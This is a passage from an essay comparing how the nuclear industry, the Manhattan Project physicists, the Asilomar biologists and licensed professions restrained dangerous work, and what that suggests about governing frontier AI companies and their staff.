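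King and Lenox list other advantages the nuclear industry had over the chemical industry. There were few nuclear operators, and government regulation limited competition among them, so a careful company was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one. The industry could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission shut the plant down. Even so, inspectors missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water.

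Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and their leaders know one another. But it has no regulator that can close a laboratory, and its companies compete fiercely. They are also less closely tied financially, at least so far. Investors paid more than the advertised range for Anthropic's shares only four months after the Hugging Face attack. If an accident at one AI company does not hurt the others, they have little selfish reason to police one another. A law that made frontier companies share the cost of one another's disasters, as nuclear operators do, would give them that reason.

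### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike tobacco executives, AI executives talk about the danger in public. A tobacco executive who acted like Dario Amodei would have announced in 1954 that cigarettes might kill a quarter of smokers and asked Congress to limit sales. This openness makes it harder for AI companies to claim later that they did not know, and it gives employees and governments something to act on. But general warnings do not reveal what a company knows about a particular product. A warning that chemicals can be dangerous would not have told DuPont's neighbors what was in their water.

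Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. An AI-assisted cyberattack could be the first kind, and the executives responsible would probably still be in their jobs when it happened. Unemployment and a gradual loss of human influence are the second kind, more like the harm from PFOA. The older industries also harmed people slowly enough for courts to eventually hold them liable, but a fast catastrophe would not leave time for that.

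AI might also do strangers far more good than cigarettes did. Executives who kept selling cigarettes after 1953 had no large benefit to weigh against the deaths, but AI executives can sincerely expect their products to cure diseases. OxyContin is a closer comparison because it did relieve severe pain. Purdue did wrong by misrepresenting the risk and promoting the drug far beyond the patients who clearly needed it, and an AI company could do the same with a valuable product.

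AI companies employ safety teams, and DuPont had people in a similar role. Its medical director sent the memos that led to the 1984 meeting, and the medical and legal departments favored stopping. They could advise the heads of the business units but not overrule them. Nobody at the meeting warned the people drinking the water.

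## Scientists and professions that tried to restrain themselves

DuPont's doctors could object to the pollution, but the plant could run without them. Scientists are sometimes in a stronger position, because nobody else can do the dangerous work. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider one danger that would have killed them along with everyone else and another that threatened mainly people in Japan.

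### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, starting a reaction that could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, the leader of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

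Many accounts add that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. His horror at the idea is reasonably well documented, but the number is not. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Polborn, quoting a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, gives three in a million, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but Bethe was not at the interview and wanted to put an end to the story.

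PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a proposal, backed by the physicist Max Tegmark, that AI companies make a calculation like Compton's before they release a superhuman system.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. But Polborn calls such a precise limit "pure fantasy". Any one model of the explosion predicts either ignition or no ignition, so the risk depended on the chance that the physicists had the wrong model. Bomb designers did make such mistakes. A hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 released two and a half times the calculated energy because its designers had assumed that one isotope in the fuel was nearly inert. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate, which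 would mean an expected loss of 23 million lives.

One percent is probably too high an estimate of the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, and Bethe's calculations suggested that a runaway reaction was very unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke 2024) notes that nobody had measured how readily the nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument against ignition in 1946, a year after the first test, and still described further work as "highly desirable". Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s.

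Polborn's own model shows why rivals might not wait for such measurements. Each player decides how powerful to make a dangerous technology, and the least careful player sets the danger for everyone. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so they all end up as reckless as the one who most wants to win. Suppose the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from extinction, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its power. Two rivals will keep increasing their power as long as each 1 percent increase lowers the chance of survival by less than about 0.024 percent. With ten rivals the figure falls to 0.009 percent, because a small increase is less likely to decide who wins, and a developer with no rival would accept no added risk.

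By the first test, in July 1945, the United States had almost no rival, since Germany had surrendered in May and the Soviet Union was years behind. The physicists could have asked to measure the nitrogen reaction first, but they went ahead without doing so. Because they were all in danger themselves, they checked the problem, but they didn't wait for a complete answer.

### What the bomb would do to other people

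Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, once he no longer feared a German bomb. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that security officers showed his superior a file accusing him of spying for the Soviets. He refuted it easily, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his resignation could not serve as a warning to anyone.

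Rotblat later asked why colleagues with similar motives had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan sooner, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide.

A group at Compton's laboratory did try to influence the decision. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it against Japan. But they argued largely from the danger to their own country. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to destroy other nations' trust and start an arms race, in which crowded American cities would be easy targets. They even argued that delay might serve the United States "quite independently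 of any humanitarian considerations". They may have chosen arguments they thought officials would listen to.

James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson turned him away with a false excuse, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government's panel of scientific advisers, which included Compton and Oppenheimer, then concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

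Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, made a more moral case. In a cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petition until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and the Nuclear Museum says that neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

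The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. Compton had advised immediate military use, according to CERN Courier. He reportedly would have canceled the project over an expected loss of 7,000 lives, yet he supported an attack that killed at least 15 times as many people.

Compton may have treated igniting the atmosphere and bombing Japan differently for reasons other than the danger to himself. Igniting the atmosphere would also have prevented all future generations from existing, and Compton thought that using the bomb would save lives overall. The scientists could have refused to carry out the test if they had found a serious danger of ignition, whereas only the president could decide whether to bomb Japan. Compton also never had to give anything up to keep to his limit, because the calculation gave the answer he wanted.

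After the war, many of the scientists formed groups that became the Federation of American Scientists, as Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes. They campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

### The pause in gene splicing

Biologists stopped some of their own work in 1974. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. By 1973 a simpler technique had made gene splicing possible in many laboratories, so Berg's restraint alone was no longer enough.

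In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would splice genes from animal viruses, including tumor-causing ones, into DNA that could copy itself. In February 1975, after a seven-month pause, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and resume the rest under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned the precautions into formal rules in 1976.

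Berg later wrote that scientists had observed the moratorium universally. It had several advantages:

- It was short and narrow, so biologists could work on something else in the meantime.
- Several of the people who signed the letter were giving up experiments of their own.
- Researchers depended on public grants, and anyone who broke the moratorium risked losing them.
- There was little money in gene splicing yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, but Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, dates from 1976.

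The biologists who paused their work were concerned for the public, but they also had reason to fear for themselves. They worked with the bacteria every day and would probably have been the first people harmed. A 1973 meeting at Asilomar had dealt with the danger that tumor viruses might give laboratory workers cancer. At the 1975 meeting, lawyers warned the biologists that they could be liable for accidents.

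The organizers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, although such weapons would mainly have harmed other people. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret program that later engineered more dangerous germs. Its scientists had no reason to follow a voluntary rule, because nobody could check whether a secret laboratory was following it.

The biologists' discipline weakened once a valuable result was within reach. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other laboratories to clone the rat gene for insulin, used a type of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they destroyed the results when they realized this and repeated the work with approved material. Nobody was hurt, and the NIH later relaxed many of its rules because gene splicing proved less dangerous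 than feared.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of similar length, at least six months, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. No leading company paused. Most of the thousands of people who signed were not training such systems. Elon Musk signed, then announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

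### Professions that can expel their members

People have to agree on a new moratorium each time a danger appears, whereas medicine and engineering have permanent rules that the state helps to enforce.

In the United States, a state medical board can revoke a doctor's license to practice, and in Britain the General Medical Council can strike a doctor off the register. Doctors are expected to put their duty to patients before loyalty to an employer. The American Medical Association's code, for example, forbids doctors to take part in executions, and in 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology warned that it could withdraw certification from members who did so.

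This kind of rule can weaken the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because it binds everyone qualified to do it. In February 2006 two anesthesiologists withdrew from the execution of Michael Morales in California on ethical grounds, after a federal judge had made their presence a condition for using the state's usual drugs. The state postponed the execution and has not carried out any since, though later court cases and a 2019 order by the governor are also reasons for that. Other states have found people willing to do the work, and many of those states keep the people's names secret so that medical boards cannot discipline them.

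Licensing prevents much less harm when the whole profession is wrong. The doctors who prescribed OxyContin too freely had licenses, and many believed what Purdue's sales representatives told them. Medical boards mostly act on complaints about individual doctors.

American engineers who offer their services to the public also need a license. A city usually won't allow a large building to go up until a licensed engineer has put a seal on the plans. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to hold public safety "paramount". If an employer overrules them in a way that endangers life, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of the two engineers responsible for the design.

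Some engineers have acted before anyone was hurt. In 1978 William LeMessurier realized that a strong storm could topple a New York skyscraper he had helped to design. He told the owner, even though he expected this to ruin him, and welders strengthened the building at night. But neither he nor the owner told the people who worked or lived nearby, and most learned of the danger from a magazine article in 1995.

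Most American engineers have no license, because states usually exempt those who work for manufacturers. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had no licensed engineer's seal to withhold when they argued against launching the Challenger in cold weather in January 1986. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

AI researchers are in a similar position to Boisjoly. The table compares them with the two licensed professions.

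| | Doctors | Engineers who design buildings | Frontier AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | License holders | License holders must approve the plans | Anyone a company hires |
| Who sets the standard | Medical boards, courts and specialist bodies | Building codes | Mostly each company |
| If the employer insists on something dangerous | The patient comes first | They must notify the authorities | They may object or leave, with some legal protection for whistleblowers |
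| Worst professional penalty | Loss of the right to practice | Loss of the right to practice | Loss of the job, often with offers from rivals |

Most important, AI developers have no equivalent of a licensed engineer's seal. If a government required a licensed safety engineer to sign off before a powerful model was released, a company could get around an engineer's refusal only by finding someone less worried who also had a license to lose. Without such a rule, protests by AI staff have worked only when many people joined in or when the company could not replace them.

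A license would be hard to design, though. Bridge engineers can calculate loads, but AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so a board could not easily show that a license holder had been negligent in approving one. Hundreds of people work on a model, and few of them can see the whole danger. A company might also choose the most lenient license holder it could find, or release the model from another country.

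### What a code of ethics does without a license

Computing has a code of ethics but doesn't require a license. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, revised its code in 2018, replacing the phrase "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" to make clear that the code offers "aspirational guidance", according to Communications of the ACM. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but that person can keep writing software.

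In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affected people's choices. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the others that it rested on the ACM code, which they showed them in a short version. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had asked online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

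The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an emissions test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and with about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed any effect smaller than roughly 25 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment shows only that the code added little to that message. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and others in which a code had no significant effect.

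Knowing about a real case may have helped more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, while about a quarter of the other students said they would. Those 19 may simply pay more attention to such things. But only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, so companies could cheaply test whether teaching their engineers about such cases changes what they do.

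Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the staff of frontier AI companies, so the closest evidence comes from surveys. In 2021 Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics. The opposition to autonomous weapons is close to a professional norm, but it did not stop several companies from signing Pentagon contracts in 2026 that critics thought left room for them.

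David Widder and colleagues asked software engineers in 2023 what happened when they had ethical concerns. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 people, whose worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because their jobs were insecure or the company's incentives conflicted with doing so. A better code of ethics would not have helped these engineers much, since they had already recognized the problem.
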